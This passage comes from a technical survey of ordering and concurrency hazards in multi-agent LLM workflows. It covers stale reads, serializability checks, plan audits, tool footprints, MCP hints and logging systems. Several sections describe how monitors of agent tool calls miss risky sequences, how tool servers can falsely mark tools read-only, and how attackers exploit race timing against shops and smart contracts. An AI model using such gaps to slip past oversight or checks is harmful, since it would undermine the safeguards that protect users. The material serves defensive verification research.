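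The implication does hold in the other direction, so a complete log without stale generations comes from a serializable run, at least if each agent performs one operation at a time. If we sort the operations by write time, write–read and write–write arrows always point to a later write. A read–write arrow from i to j can point backwards only if j writes after i reads and before i writes, which is the timing of a stale generation. Every cycle needs at least one backward arrow, so a run with no such timing has no cycle. The timing does no harm if j writes the same value that i read.

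In the canary case, the definition flags A because the list of services changed after A read it and before A made its repair. It does not flag B, which had finished writing before A replaced the image, even though B's canary needed correcting. A warning may therefore point to an agent other than the one whose work needs repair.

Khan describes the detectors as "sound and complete", meaning that each reports an anomaly exactly when the log satisfies the written definition. Khan proved this with Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, which rules out programming errors in the detectors but not gaps in the log or in the definitions. For example, an ordinary log does not record which operations relied on which, so the cascade detector looks for a value that an agent read but no surviving operation wrote. Its code matches this substitute definition exactly, but the definition also covers harmless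 cases, such as a value that was already there when logging began.

Gaps in the log may be the larger problem. Lyu and colleagues cite another of Khan's systems, S-Bus, which uses agents' network traffic to reconstruct what they have read. On a coding workload, it missed 74% of the reads, and a checker cannot draw an arrow from a read that isn't in the log. The definition of stale generation also doesn't take into account whether the newer value would have changed the agent's decision, which affects how many warnings matter.

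### What an agent could have known

Khan's model puts all operations in one log, whose length serves as a clock. Agents that run on different machines and exchange messages may have no such log. Even if someone assembles one afterwards, an agent may not have known about the events that precede its own actions in the log.

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example from code review. A TestRunner agent tests a patch, and a Committer agent decides whether to merge it into the main code. The TestRunner reports that the patch passed. A later test fails, but the Committer merges the patch before the message about the failure arrives. A log sorted by time would show the failure before the merge, so the Committer would seem to have ignored the failure.

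Vector clocks, which the race detector in the previous section used for threads, can settle what the Committer could have known. Here each agent has a counter, and the clocks travel with the messages. With only these two agents, and with the TestRunner's count first, the case runs as follows:

1. The TestRunner records the pass, at (1, 0), and sends the result, at (2, 0).
2. The Committer receives the result, at (2, 1).
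3. The TestRunner finds the failure, at (3, 0), and sends a second message.
4. The Committer decides to merge, at (2, 2), before that message arrives.

The Committer's clock included only two TestRunner events, and the failure was the third. The TestRunner had no information about the merge either, so the merge and the failure have no causal order.

Causal Past Logic is a language for writing conditions on what an agent could have known. The central condition for the merge is

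@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed).

The part before the bracket selects the latest TestRunner event that the Committer could have information about, and S means "since". The condition therefore holds if, as of that event, the tests had passed and no failure or new round of testing had followed. A second condition requires the result to be for the version that the Committer is about to merge, so that an old pass cannot justify merging a new patch. Each agent evaluates its own conditions, using values sent with the messages.

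Bollig proved that the value each agent computes always matches the condition's formal meaning, and checked the core of the proof in the proof assistant Lean. In the code-review example, monitoring took up to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. Writing the conditions takes some care. In a small trial, a coding agent using GPT-6 Astra wrote such conditions correctly in all six runs, but in one it first applied "since" to the wrong agent's history and corrected this only after its own tests failed.

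In the example, the condition permits the merge, so a patch with a failing test is still merged. The monitor can show that the Committer did not ignore a warning, but preventing the merge would require the Committer to ask for the latest result and the TestRunner to answer before anything changed. The clocks also track only messages, so two agents that influence each other through a shared folder would appear independent unless the folder had its own clock.

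### Lost updates in working software

Khan reproduced a bug from deer-flow, an agent application by ByteDance. A user had reported in May 2026 that the to-do list was visible while the agents worked but vanished when they finished. The application uses LangGraph, which by default keeps only the last value written to a shared field. A later step had left its to-do field empty, and the empty value replaced the list. When Khan ran the case with two items on the list, both disappeared under the default rule and both survived under a rule that merges updates. The repair then conflicted with another component that declared the same field with an incompatible type, and undoing the repair brought the bug back.

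Khan classifies this as a silent lost update and proves, for a model of LangGraph's fields, that a rule that appends every update loses none of them. But the case is weak evidence about concurrency, because the workflow would lose the list even if no steps ran in parallel. The empty value came from a later step, so as described, the steps may have run one after another, and a precedence graph would then contain no cycle. Khan does not claim that the bug meets the definition of a stale generation.

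A test of Letta, which lets several agents share a block of memory, is closer to the classical race. In each of six runs, Khan asked four agents at once to add their next step to a shared plan. Of the 24 additions, 18 disappeared without an error. Letta's documentation warns of such losses and advises giving each agent a separate section.

LangGraph stops with an error if two parallel steps write to the same field and no merging rule exists. Khan found 34 outside projects on GitHub with reports or code changes that mentioned this error. The count shows that developers run into such conflicts, but not how often, and it excludes cases where data was lost without an error.

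### How common are these failures?

Khan's counts of stale generations vary from none to all, depending on the setting:

| Setting | Runs | With a stale generation |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered: two agents edit and review one document | 100 | 100% |
| Engineered: three agents handle a support ticket in turn | 100 | 35% |
| Engineered: one agent plans, another executes | 100 | 1% |
| Cookbook-style: agents share a workspace | 100 | 90% |
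| Cookbook-style: five scenarios without shared state | 500 | 0% |
| Existing traces from six agent frameworks | 600 | 0% |

The first three rows are weak evidence about ordinary use because the workloads were engineered. In the editing task, both agents had to read the document before either wrote to it, which guaranteed the result. Khan presents these rates as a test of whether the detector can tell workloads apart. Lyu and colleagues also engineered conflicts, writing a second task to clash with each original one because the original tasks never competed for the same things. On the ten resulting pairs, agents without any coordination reached an acceptable result in only 13% of trials.

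For the next two rows, Khan modelled six scenarios on the example workflows that accompany two popular frameworks, LangGraph and AutoGen. Stale generations occurred in 90 of the 600 sessions (15%), all in the one scenario where agents read and wrote a shared workspace. The other scenarios could hardly have produced any, since a stale generation by definition requires something shared to change. Some of the 90 may have been trivial. In the session Khan describes, one agent read a task that began "Plan and execute", and another later changed the opening to "Continue executing".

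The last row bears on a wider dispute over whether failures blamed on poor coordination between agents are really concurrency failures. Yang and colleagues argue in their position paper that many are. Part of their evidence is MAST, a collection of failed runs that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025 with a classification of what went wrong. In MAST, 36.9% of failures fall under "inter-agent misalignment", which Yang and colleagues attribute to stale reads and inconsistent state. In another benchmark, Silo-Bench, they trace premature submissions (37.2% of failures) to agents not waiting for one another, and failures to reach consensus (29.9%) to conflicting states.

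Khan ran the detector on MAST's traces and found no stale generation in any of the 600 that it could analyze. If those traces were a random sample, the true rate would be below 0.61% with 95% confidence. They were not random, because Khan could convert only 48% of the 1,242 traces into the required format. Four frameworks supplied 585 of the 600, while AG2 supplied only 13 of its 597 traces and another framework supplied none. The conversion also had to infer shared items from the names of tools and their arguments, so it could have missed some. Even so, this evidence is more direct than that of Yang and colleagues, who reinterpreted a category by its name, since an agent can misunderstand another agent's message without any race. Khan examined the runs themselves and found few in which agents read and then wrote anything shared.

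Yang and colleagues have better evidence from experiments that change how agents share their work. In one such study, CAID, coding agents succeeded on 63.3% of tasks when each had a separate copy of the code and on 55.5% when they shared a workspace. One agent working alone succeeded on 57.2%. This suggests that interference can cancel the benefit of extra agents, although separate copies might also help for other reasons, such as giving each agent fewer files to consider.

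The two positions conflict less than they appear to from the headline figures. Yang and colleagues limit their claim to agents that read or modify shared state while they reason, and Khan found that such sharing was rare in the traces but produced stale generations where it occurred. Khan also tested sixteen standard ways of arranging agents, using three families of models. The six arrangements that let one agent read state while another was writing it produced a stale generation in all 20 runs of each, and the other ten never produced one.

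Nobody has measured the rate in deployed systems. Khan found no framework that leaves agents with an old copy of its shared state for long, because LangGraph and Letta both supply the current version whenever the model generates. But that protects only the state that the framework manages. In the canary case, the services were outside any framework, and A's list of them stayed in its context. Agents that work directly on shared code, clusters and documents are exposed in the same way. MAST's traces may not represent these agents well, because many of the traces come from frameworks built around conversation.

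### When every order passes

A serializable run can still be wrong, as when the agent shared the folder with a client whom the manager had just removed. Adding an auditor makes it worse. Suppose the agent reads the list of approved clients at 9:00, the manager removes the client at 9:10, an auditor confirms at 9:20 that the client has no access to the folder, and the agent shares it at 9:30. The run is serializable because it has the same result as running the auditor, then the agent, then the manager. Yet the manager finished before the auditor began, so the equivalent sequence reverses their actual order. Papadimitriou also defined a stricter class of runs, in which transactions that do not overlap must keep their actual order. This run falls outside that class, but it would qualify without the auditor because the agent's work overlaps the manager's.

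The payment to the contractor shows a limit that no rule about time removes. Suppose one agent makes call 5, which adds 200 to the payment of 1,000, and another makes call 6, which withholds 10%. If each tool reads the payment and writes back a new figure, four results are possible:

| What happens | Final payment | Serializable? |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 is in place before the withholding starts | 1,080 | yes |
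| The withholding is complete before the 200 arrives | 1,100 | yes |
| Both tools read 1,000, and the withholding writes last | 900 | no |
| Both tools read 1,000, and the addition writes last | 1,200 | no |

The check catches the two races and accepts both remaining results. If the company intended 1,080, a run that passes the check can still overpay the contractor by 20.

Lyu and colleagues treat a case like this as a failure of specification, not of concurrency. Their guarantee assumes that, whatever the order, each agent starts from a state in which its task makes sense. Their system, CoAgent, picks one order when the agents start and makes the run match it, but the guarantee does not cover whether the company needed that order.

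A checker can enforce the right order if someone states it. The requirement "5 before 6" becomes an arrow in the precedence graph from the agent that adds the 200 to the agent that withholds. If the withholding takes effect first, the addition reads the reduced payment, which produces a write–read arrow in the opposite direction. The two arrows form a cycle, so the run fails the check. The requirement has to come from someone who knows what the 200 is for, because the tools read and write the same payment whether the 200 is extra pay or a refund of expenses.

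## Can one agent's plan be checked for order before it runs?

A serializability check reads a log, so it finds a mistake only after the agents have made it. A single agent's plan can be checked earlier, because it lists the calls before any of them runs. The checker determines whether the plan permits two orders with different results. Tests on pairs of calls can show that no such orders exist, so the checker does not have to try every order.

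### The audit step by step

The audit starts from a plan and produces a list of pairs whose order may matter but which the plan leaves free:

1. List the calls, including their arguments.
2. Attach to each call a footprint or a tool contract, which is a statement of what must hold before the call and what the call changes.
3. Test each pair. The crudest test looks for conflicts between footprints, and finer ones use the contracts to determine whether the two calls commute.
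4. For each pair that fails, check whether the plan orders it. A chain is enough: if the plan puts A before B and B before C, it also puts A before C.
5. Flag every failing pair that the plan leaves free, and have the agent or a person choose an order.

Once no flags remain, every sequence the plan permits ends in the same state. The earlier argument about swapping neighbouring calls still holds, because no swap has to reverse a pair the plan orders.

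A plan can pass this check and still put its steps in the wrong order. For example, a plan that explicitly deletes an account before copying its files would pass, because it specifies the order of those two steps.

The audit also needs a plan, but many agents decide on each call only after seeing the last result, and an argument such as a file name may come from an earlier reply. A checker can then audit the calls that are about to start together, or use a wide footprint such as "some file in F" until the agent knows the name.

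### The six calls again

The contractor's account makes a convenient test. Suppose the footprints treat each folder as a single item:

| Call | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the files into F | contractor's files | folder F |
| 2. Delete the account | | account, contractor's files |
| 3. Remove the salary sheet | folder F | folder F |
| 4. Share F with a client | folder F | F's access list |
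| 5. Add 200 | payment | payment |
| 6. Withhold 10% | payment | payment |

Call 4 counts as a read of F because it lets someone else see whatever the folder contains. With these footprints, 5 of the 15 pairs conflict, and if the plan states no order, the checker flags all five:

| Pair | What depends on the order | Hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | whether the files survive | yes |
| 1 and 3 | nothing, unless a copied file has the salary sheet's name | no |
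| 1 and 4 | whether the files arrive just before or just after the client gets access | no |
| 3 and 4 | whether the client can open the salary sheet for a while | yes |
| 5 and 6 | whether the contractor gets 1,080 or 1,100 | yes |

Ordering the three hazardous pairs leaves 90 of the 720 sequences. A cautious agent might respond to all five flags by also putting the copy before both the removal and the sharing. That leaves 45 sequences, all harmless, but the client then has to wait for a slow copy to finish.

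A finer test, which checks whether the final states match, would clear the pair 1 and 4, and also 1 and 3 if the file names differ. But it would also clear 3 and 4, the pair that can expose the salary sheet. The crude test catches this hazard only because it treats sharing as reading. The finer test would need the invariant about salary sheets to catch it.

### Order in AI planning

AI planning researchers have studied a very similar problem for decades. Their programs search for actions that lead to a goal, using exact descriptions of what each action requires and changes. Graphplan, an influential planner from the 1990s, lets two actions share a time step only if neither undoes something the other requires or produces.

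Other planners record causal links, which show which action supplies a condition that a later action needs. An action that would destroy the condition threatens the link, so it must come before the action that supplies the condition or after the one that needs it. In the contractor's case, the starting state supplies the condition "the files exist", and the copy needs it. The deletion threatens this link and cannot come before the starting state, so it must come after the copy.

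*LOGIV* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses both ideas to control robots. Its system starts from a sequence of actions that a separate program has checked. For each condition an action needs, the system finds the nearest earlier action that supplies it and draws an arrow between the two actions. It draws further arrows between actions that interfere or need the same arm or gripper. All the arrows follow the original sequence, so the system doesn't have to work out their direction.

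Lu and colleagues do not claim that every order the arrows permit is valid, and the robot rechecks its conditions before and after each action. In trials with deliberate disturbances, removing the dependency checks lowered the success rate from 60% to 48%. The descriptions cover only conditions that are true or false. In such a description, calls 5 and 6 might each make "the payment has been adjusted" true, and the planner would detect no interference between them.

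Planning research also deals with the opposite fault, too much order. A fixed sequence of six calls imposes 15 ordering requirements, one for each pair of calls, although three are enough for the contractor's account. *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans* (Bäckström 2011, first published in 1998) distinguishes two ways to loosen a plan. *Deordering* only removes requirements, while *reordering* may also add or reverse them. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) takes its definitions of both from that article, and they require the plan to be valid before and after the change.

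Removing ordering requirements until no more can be removed is computationally easy. Finding the version with the fewest requirements is NP-hard for both deordering and reordering, and hard even to approximate. This is partly because several actions may supply the same condition, and the best choice of supplier for one action can force extra ordering requirements elsewhere. However, Bäckström shows that for most common planning languages, a fast algorithm can find the deordering that finishes soonest when actions run in parallel.

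### An audit of configuration scripts

The closest existing model for the audit is *Rehearsal* (Shambaugh, Weiss and Guha, 2015), a tool for checking scripts in Puppet, a widely used language for configuring computers. A Puppet script lists resources such as software packages, files and user accounts, and Puppet may set them up in any order that the script does not rule out. The script is therefore a partially ordered plan, and *Rehearsal* determines whether all the permitted orders have the same effect.

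In one example, a Puppet script creates a user account and puts a settings file in the user's home folder. If Puppet creates the file first, it fails because the folder does not exist yet. Stating the order in the script fixes this. Another script is meant to remove the Perl language and install the compiler for the Go language, which needed Perl on the version of Linux in the example. If Puppet removes Perl first, installing Go brings it back. If Puppet installs Go first, removing Perl removes Go too. Puppet reports success both times, but neither order leaves Go installed without Perl. An audit would flag this pair, but the only repair is to change the request.

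Rehearsal translates each resource into a small program of file operations and then compares footprints. With ordinary footprints, almost all packages seemed to conflict, because most of them create shared folders such as /usr/bin if they are missing. Shambaugh and colleagues therefore added a separate kind of access for "make sure that this folder exists", and two such accesses do not conflict. When comparing footprints cannot settle whether order matters, Rehearsal uses an SMT solver to check whether different orders can produce different results from the same starting state. This lets it accept some scripts with pairs of resources that do not commute. For example, several packages may write different versions of a file, but their order does not affect the file's final contents if a later step always replaces it.

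Rehearsal found order bugs in six of 13 scripts from public collections, including one that nobody had noticed before. Several scripts omitted the rule that a package must come before its configuration file. Rehearsal checked every script in under two seconds with all its shortcuts, but without the commutativity test it had not finished four of them after ten minutes. An earlier prototype, which installed the resources in different orders on isolated copies of a system, needed several hours for scripts with fewer than ten resources.

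Unnecessary ordering requirements also caused problems. A script for C++ programmers installs the tool m4 before the tool make, and a script for OCaml programmers installs them in the opposite order. Neither order is necessary, but Puppet cannot combine the two scripts because their requirements form a cycle. An agent that responds to every warning by adding an ordering requirement could create the same problem when someone merges its plan with another.

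Rehearsal also checks whether running a script twice has the same effect as running it once, which matters for agents that retry. A script that copies a file and then deletes the original fails this test, because the second run has nothing to copy. The check is fast because the order check has already shown that all orders are equivalent, so Rehearsal only needs to test one of them.

The analysis is sound (it misses no hazard of the kind it covers) only if its models of the resources are accurate. The models omit files that some packages create through extra scripts after installation. More importantly, Rehearsal cannot handle Puppet scripts that contain shell commands, because a shell command can change any file. The researchers chose 13 test scripts that had none. A coding agent may do most of its work through a shell, so Rehearsal would be unable to check many of the plans that most need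 an audit.

### Attackers who choose the order

In web applications, the calls come from different users, and some may want the calls to run in the wrong order. Warszawski and Bailis (2017), in *ACIDRain*, studied online shops. Suppose a shop reads the balance of a gift card, approves a purchase and then reduces the balance. Two purchases sent at the same moment can both read the full balance and both spend it. With few customers, this rarely happens by accident, but an attacker can keep sending pairs of requests until one pair succeeds.

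The 2AD tool from *ACIDRain* takes a record of ordinary use and looks for harmful ways the recorded requests could have interleaved, so it can find a flaw that has never caused damage. The *ACIDRain* presentation reports 22 new vulnerabilities affecting up to two million shop sites. Some let attackers overspend gift cards or steal stock. Five arose because the database's default protection was too weak. In the others, the programmers had not grouped the related steps into one transaction, so stronger protection within each transaction would not have helped.

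An agent's tools may have the same flaw, since a call that looks like one step to the agent can be several unprotected steps inside the service. Database records alone may not be enough to find such flaws. Chen, Kwon and Lee argue in *RACEDB* that automated detectors are often inadequate because requests can conflict through a complicated mix of application logic and database operations.

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain. Users submit calls to them, and the network decides the order in which the calls take effect. *Exploiting The Laws of Order in Smart Contracts* (2018) defines an event-ordering bug as two orderings of the same calls that both run without error but produce different results. In one example, an owner lets someone spend up to 300 tokens and later lowers the limit to 100. A spender who transfers 100 after the change has used up the limit, but one who transfers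 100 just before it can still transfer another 100 afterward. An agent that reduces a colleague's spending limit could run into the same problem.

The paper's tool, EthRacer, looks for such bugs by running sequences of calls on a simulated blockchain. To reduce the number of sequences, it ignores calls that neither read nor write shared data, and it works out which pairs can run in only one order because the other order causes an error. Each warning comes with two sequences that a person can replay, so the difference in results is always real.

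EthRacer flagged 7% to 11% of more than ten thousand contracts, and about half of the flagged contracts had real bugs. For 95% of the contracts, it averaged 18.5 minutes per contract. It found all 78 true bugs that an earlier tool, Oyente, had found, and 674 that earlier tools had missed. Oyente compares only two calls at a time and looks only for differences in the contract's balance. Testing pairs from one starting state can miss bugs, because two calls may commute in that state but clash after a third call has changed it, so the audit's pair tests have to cover every state the plan could reach.

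EthRacer's second shortcut would be dangerous for agents. If an agent deletes the contractor's account before copying the files, the copy fails and the files are lost. EthRacer would discard that order as invalid and not report it.

### Parts of the audit that exist for agents

No published tool seems to run the whole audit on AI agents' plans, but researchers have built and tested several parts of it.

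Checking a plan before it runs is already practical. *Prefix Executability* also tested a second language model as a verifier that checks in advance whether each call in a plan can run. If it finds a fault, the agent revises the plan. With GPT-5.4, agents that followed unchecked plans completed 47% of runs without an invalid call on one benchmark and 48% on another, compared with 94% on both when the verifier was used.

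Agents with unchecked plans still did at least as well on final success, because they often recovered from a failed call. Recovery is much harder when the plan deletes files or sends money. The verifier also checks only the plan's stated order. It would approve "copy, then delete" even though a tool runner might start both calls at once.

Testing pairs is harder, mainly because most tools come with a description in ordinary language instead of a footprint. *ParaAgent* uses three language models to judge these descriptions and vote on whether one tool depends on another, with a fourth to break ties. For a library of 50,011 tools, this produced 43,087 required dependencies and 104,416 optional ones. The agent writes its own dependencies into each plan and then works in layers, simultaneously starting all calls that have no unfinished prerequisites. During training, it receives a reward if its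 dependencies match those in the library and its schedule respects them.

This is close to steps 3 and 4 of the audit, but it happens during training, not before each run. It also has the same weakness as tests based on needs, so the agent could place the copy and the deletion in the same layer.

*Mind the Gap* provides some evidence of how well a language model judges pairs of tools. Its benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, contains 66 tasks in settings such as banking, travel and office work. The researchers labelled a task vulnerable if one call reads something and a later call assumes it has not changed. By this broad standard, 56 tasks were vulnerable. GPT-4o judged every ordered pair of tools from their descriptions alone, and a monitor raised an alarm when a risky pair appeared in an agent's calls.

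The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions and only 14% in the agent's own sequences. It scored 0.62 and 0.57 respectively at telling vulnerable cases from safe ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models newer than GPT-4o would probably do better, but the researchers attribute the poor result to missing information, which a better model would not supply. Their own labels took into account the user's request and the actual calls, while GPT-4o saw only what each tool does in general, and a label for a pair of tools can't reflect whether two particular calls concern the same file.

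Of the other defences they tried, rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. Combining two risky calls into one tool helped more. It cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, which leaves an attacker much less time but does not make the order safe.

### Learning the order from past runs

Another approach infers the necessary order of steps from records of successful runs instead of from tool descriptions. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies this to tasks such as setting up cloud servers. If some successful runs created the network switch before the security group and others did the reverse, the order of those two steps probably does not matter. If every run created the security group before adding rules to it, that order may be necessary, or it may be a habit of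 the agents. The method therefore needs runs from agents that work in different ways.

Their method, called BPOP, calculates how probable it is that A must precede B, that B must precede A, and that the two are free. It allows for a small rate of errors in the records. It also assumes that agents tend to start with steps that many others depend on. It then requires A before B if

P(A must precede B) ≥ α,

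where α is a threshold that the user chooses. Li and colleagues recommend α = 1/3 when nobody knows the true order. Suppose the three probabilities are 0.40, 0.05 and 0.55. The steps are most likely free, but the method still puts A first, because 0.40 is above the threshold. This caution makes sense because the two possible errors have very different costs. A needless requirement only slows the work down, while a missing one can make a step run too early and crash.

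If past agents always copied the contractor's files before deleting the account, a method that learns from past runs would learn that order but, unlike a test based on needs, not the reason for it. The payment is harder for this method, because both orders run without error. If the records include both orders and count both as successes, the method will treat the order as free, even if half of those contractors received the wrong amount. The footprint test flags this pair without any records, because both calls write the payment.

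### Keeping the order when the calls start

An audit is useful only if the software that runs the calls keeps to the order the audit found necessary. A batch of parallel calls is in effect a plan with no order requirements, even if the model listed the calls in a sensible sequence. This caused failures in Khan's test of LangGraph's tool runner. The calls' effects landed out of order in 4 of 12 cases when GPT-4o mini put two calls in a batch, and in 18 of 18 when it put all five steps in one batch.

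Khan tested LangGraph 1.2.5, which had no setting to preserve the listed order, although a user of its JavaScript version had asked for one. Khan replaced the standard runner with one that waits for each call to finish before starting the next. The effects then occurred in that order in all 33 batches, compared with 9 of 33 under the standard runner.

In that test, every step depended on earlier ones, so running them in order gave up little parallelism. In the contractor's case, the same runner would make the payment wait for the file copy, although the two are unrelated. An audit would let them run in parallel and enforce an order only where it changes the result. Running calls in the listed order also works only if the model lists them correctly. If the model lists the deletion first, the new runner will delete the files first every time.

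### Whether one check covers later runs

If an agent always made the same plan for the same task, a company could audit the plan once and approve it permanently. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tested this consistency by having six models each do 19 tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same call, so any variation came from the models.

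Yagubyan compared the names of the tools in each pair of runs. The similarity of two sequences s and t is

1 − (edits needed to turn s into t) / (length of the longer sequence),

where an edit inserts, removes or replaces one call. The average was 0.87. Over ten runs of a task, the models produced between 1.6 and 3.3 different sequences on average, with Llama 3.3 70B the least consistent. Of the differences between runs, 60% began within the first two steps. More consistent agents were also more often correct: the success rate was 90.2% where the similarity was at least 0.90 and 61.2% where it was lower.

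These figures come from a small set of tasks and models that newer ones have since replaced. They do not isolate changes of order, because the measure also counts missing and extra calls. The measure also does not distinguish harmful reorderings from harmless ones. Swapping the copy and the deletion in the contractor's plan takes two edits, which gives a similarity of 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. Swapping the deletion and the removal of the salary sheet also gives 0.67, although those two calls commute. Counting only swaps of pairs that do not commute would measure risk better.

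The arguments varied more than the choice of tools did, and their average overlap between runs was 0.69. Yagubyan found that this variation had no significant effect on success, since much of it was in wording, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. But a small difference in an argument can change the footprint, which matters for an audit. If one run copies the files into F and the next copies them into a folder that the client can already open, approving the first plan does not justify approving the second. A checker therefore has to audit each plan as the agent produces it, using that run's arguments.

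## What must the checker know about each tool?

A plan lists each call's name and arguments, but these do not show everything the call will read and change. Someone has to supply that information, and the audit is only as reliable as what they supply.

For a check that compares footprints, it is possible to state exactly what reliability requires. Let R(A) and W(A) be what call A really reads and writes, and let R′(A) and W′(A) be the footprint that the checker uses. If

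R(A) ⊆ R′(A) and W(A) ⊆ W′(A) for every call A,

then the checker misses no conflicting pair. When two calls really conflict, one of them writes an item that the other reads or writes. That item appears in both footprints, so the footprints conflict too. And because calls that do not conflict commute, the checker also finds every pair whose order could change the result.

The condition allows footprints to be too wide, which can cause false alarms, but not too narrow, which can hide hazards. A checker could satisfy the condition by assuming that every call reads and writes everything, but it would then flag every pair of calls. Lyu and colleagues rely on a similar condition in their correctness proof for CoAgent. They assume that every action on shared state goes through a registered tool and stays within the footprint declared for it.

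### Footprints from the tool's author

In CoAgent, whoever registers a tool declares what it reads and writes. The system arranges shared resources in a tree, which includes files and folders as well as resources that no single file represents, such as a whole cluster. Certain parameters of each tool name the resources that a call will read or write, so CoAgent can take the footprint directly from the arguments. The agent only fills in those parameters, and CoAgent builds the actual request from them, which makes it harder for a call to touch anything undeclared.

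This does not work for a shell, a single tool that can run any program. A shell keeps no record of what its commands read or write, and no algorithm can determine everything an arbitrary program will do. For systems that offer only a shell, Lyu and colleagues add a second agent, the ToolSmith, which builds tools for the others. The ToolSmith can read the whole system but cannot change it. Every conflict involves a write, so the ToolSmith can run alongside the other agents without a footprint of its own. When a working agent needs something no tool provides, it describes the need or submits the shell command it wants to run. The ToolSmith works out what the command reads and writes, adds a way to undo any change, and returns a restricted tool that does the same job.

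Lyu and colleagues tested this on 71 tasks that involved finding and repairing faults in a Kubernetes cluster, starting with no tools. The ToolSmith built 25 tools, half of them within the first 13 tasks. Thirteen tools only read, and the other 12 made changes that CoAgent could undo. Agents with these tools completed 63 of the 71 tasks, compared with 45 for agents with an ordinary shell, and took about 20% less time. Part of the benefit came from the list of tools rather than the footprints, because the list gave agents ideas about what to check. For example, seeing a tool that lists network ports could prompt an agent to compare the ports. The test shows that a model can build a useful set of tools this way, but not that the footprints were complete, since a task can succeed even if a footprint omits something.

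### Hints from outside suppliers

Agents also use tools built by other organizations. Many of these tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The official blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four yes-or-no hints that a tool's author can attach:

| Hint | Question | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | no |
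| Destructive | If it makes changes, can it do more than add things? | yes |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | no |
| Open-world | Does it deal with outside people or systems? | yes |

Many tools lack these hints. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) surveyed 98,291 tools on servers listed in the official MCP registry and found that 26.0% had none. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four hints for each. Without that publisher, the share with no hints rises to 47.2%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools from randomly chosen servers. Each server in that sample had hints on either all its tools or none.

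A checker could learn little about order even from a full set of hints. Calls to two read-only tools commute, but the hints do not settle any other pair. The idempotent hint does not help because, as Trofimov and Novikov point out, idempotence and commutativity are independent. Adding 1 to a counter commutes with adding 1 again even though each repeat changes the result, and deleting a file is safe to repeat but does not commute with reading the file. Commutativity is a property of a pair of operations, so Trofimov and Novikov argue that the declaration must come from the resource that both operations use. If two companies' tools write to the same calendar, neither company can describe the other's tool, but the calendar's owner could state which changes commute.

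A checker also cannot assume that the hints are true, because a server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. The protocol therefore requires the software that calls the tools to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The same blog post distinguishes a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which some mechanism enforces. A sound checker needs contracts. With an untrusted server, it would have to use the cautious assumptions in the table's last column, under which almost every pair might conflict.

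A July 2026 change to the Model Context Protocol makes some footprints easier to see. According to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), it no longer keeps sessions. A server that needs to keep state between calls now issues a handle, which the agent passes as an ordinary argument. A checker can therefore detect that two calls with the same handle share state, although two different handles might still lead to the same record.

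Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, notes that the new version still does not determine whether a write is safe to repeat or whether a tool should reject a write based on old data. Wang also measured the effect of such details by changing only the tool's interface and keeping the model, task and fault the same. Across three model families, interfaces that made effects explicit and guarded against unsafe writes reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points and unsafe changes by 50.0.

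### Contracts learned from evidence

If the author of a tool supplies no contract, a language model can try to write one. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, tested this on 100 invented tools for which they already had correct contracts. The models saw different kinds of evidence, from the tool's name alone to its full documentation and records of the state before and after a call. Babu and Iyer scored the results with

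F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's entries that are correct and R is the share of the correct entries that it found. With documentation and records together, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on what each tool requires and 0.98 on what it produces.

The records helped because documentation is written for people. For example, a calendar search may be documented as returning "a list of events", while the next tool needs the identifier of one event. A record of the search shows that the identifier is available afterwards.

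The complete contract was right for only 77% of the tools. If errors were independent, a plan that used six different tools would have six correct contracts only about 21% of the time, since 0.77⁶ ≈ 0.21. The danger is smaller than this suggests, because harmless extra entries also count as errors. The errors hardly mattered in Babu and Iyer's application, which used the contracts to show an agent only the tool it needed next. Agents succeeded on 98% of tasks with the learned contracts and 99% with the correct ones.

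Checking order is harder because the checker must also know what each call destroys. Babu and Iyer's contracts list only what a tool requires and produces, so a checker using them, like the tests based on needs, could treat deleting the contractor's account as unrelated to copying the files. Babu and Iyer also acknowledge that records of ordinary use may never show a rare effect, and that real tools' usage limits and side effects are hard to reproduce in a test like theirs.

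### Reads reconstructed from traffic

Another approach is to observe what agents read. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a system that sits between agents and their shared data and logs which version of each item an agent fetches. When the agent tries to write, S-Bus compares the logged versions with the current ones and rejects the write if any other item the agent fetched has changed.

In Khan's example, several agents work on a bug in the web framework Django. One agent reads the database design, which specifies PostgreSQL, and starts writing a script for that database. Another agent then changes the design to SQLite. The script goes into a separate file, so the two agents never write to the same place. S-Bus still rejects the script because the design has changed, and the first agent rereads the design and writes a correct version.

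S-Bus can act only on the reads it detects. In the coding test where it missed 74% of them, it detected between 16.4% and 48.9%, depending on the type of task. It missed a read when the agent referred to a shared item from its conversation history instead of fetching it again. Keeping the log for a whole session raised coverage to 99.8% of the items that agents reported using. But the agents overreported their use. In a sample of the reported uses, a human reviewer rejected 49% and a language model rejected 32%. Khan therefore estimates that S-Bus covers less than 70% of the reads that actually influenced an agent.

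The check works well for the reads that S-Bus can observe. In a test where agents planned data systems together, with the check off, 590 of 639 writes relied on data that had since changed. With the check on, none of 638 did. However, S-Bus records what an agent reads only as the agent reads it, so it cannot supply footprints for a plan that has not yet run.

### What footprints leave out

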